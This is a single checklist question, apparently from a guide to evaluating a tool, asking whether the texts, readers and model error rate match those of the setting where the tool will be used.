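9. Are the texts, the readers and the model's error rate similar to those where the tool will be used?
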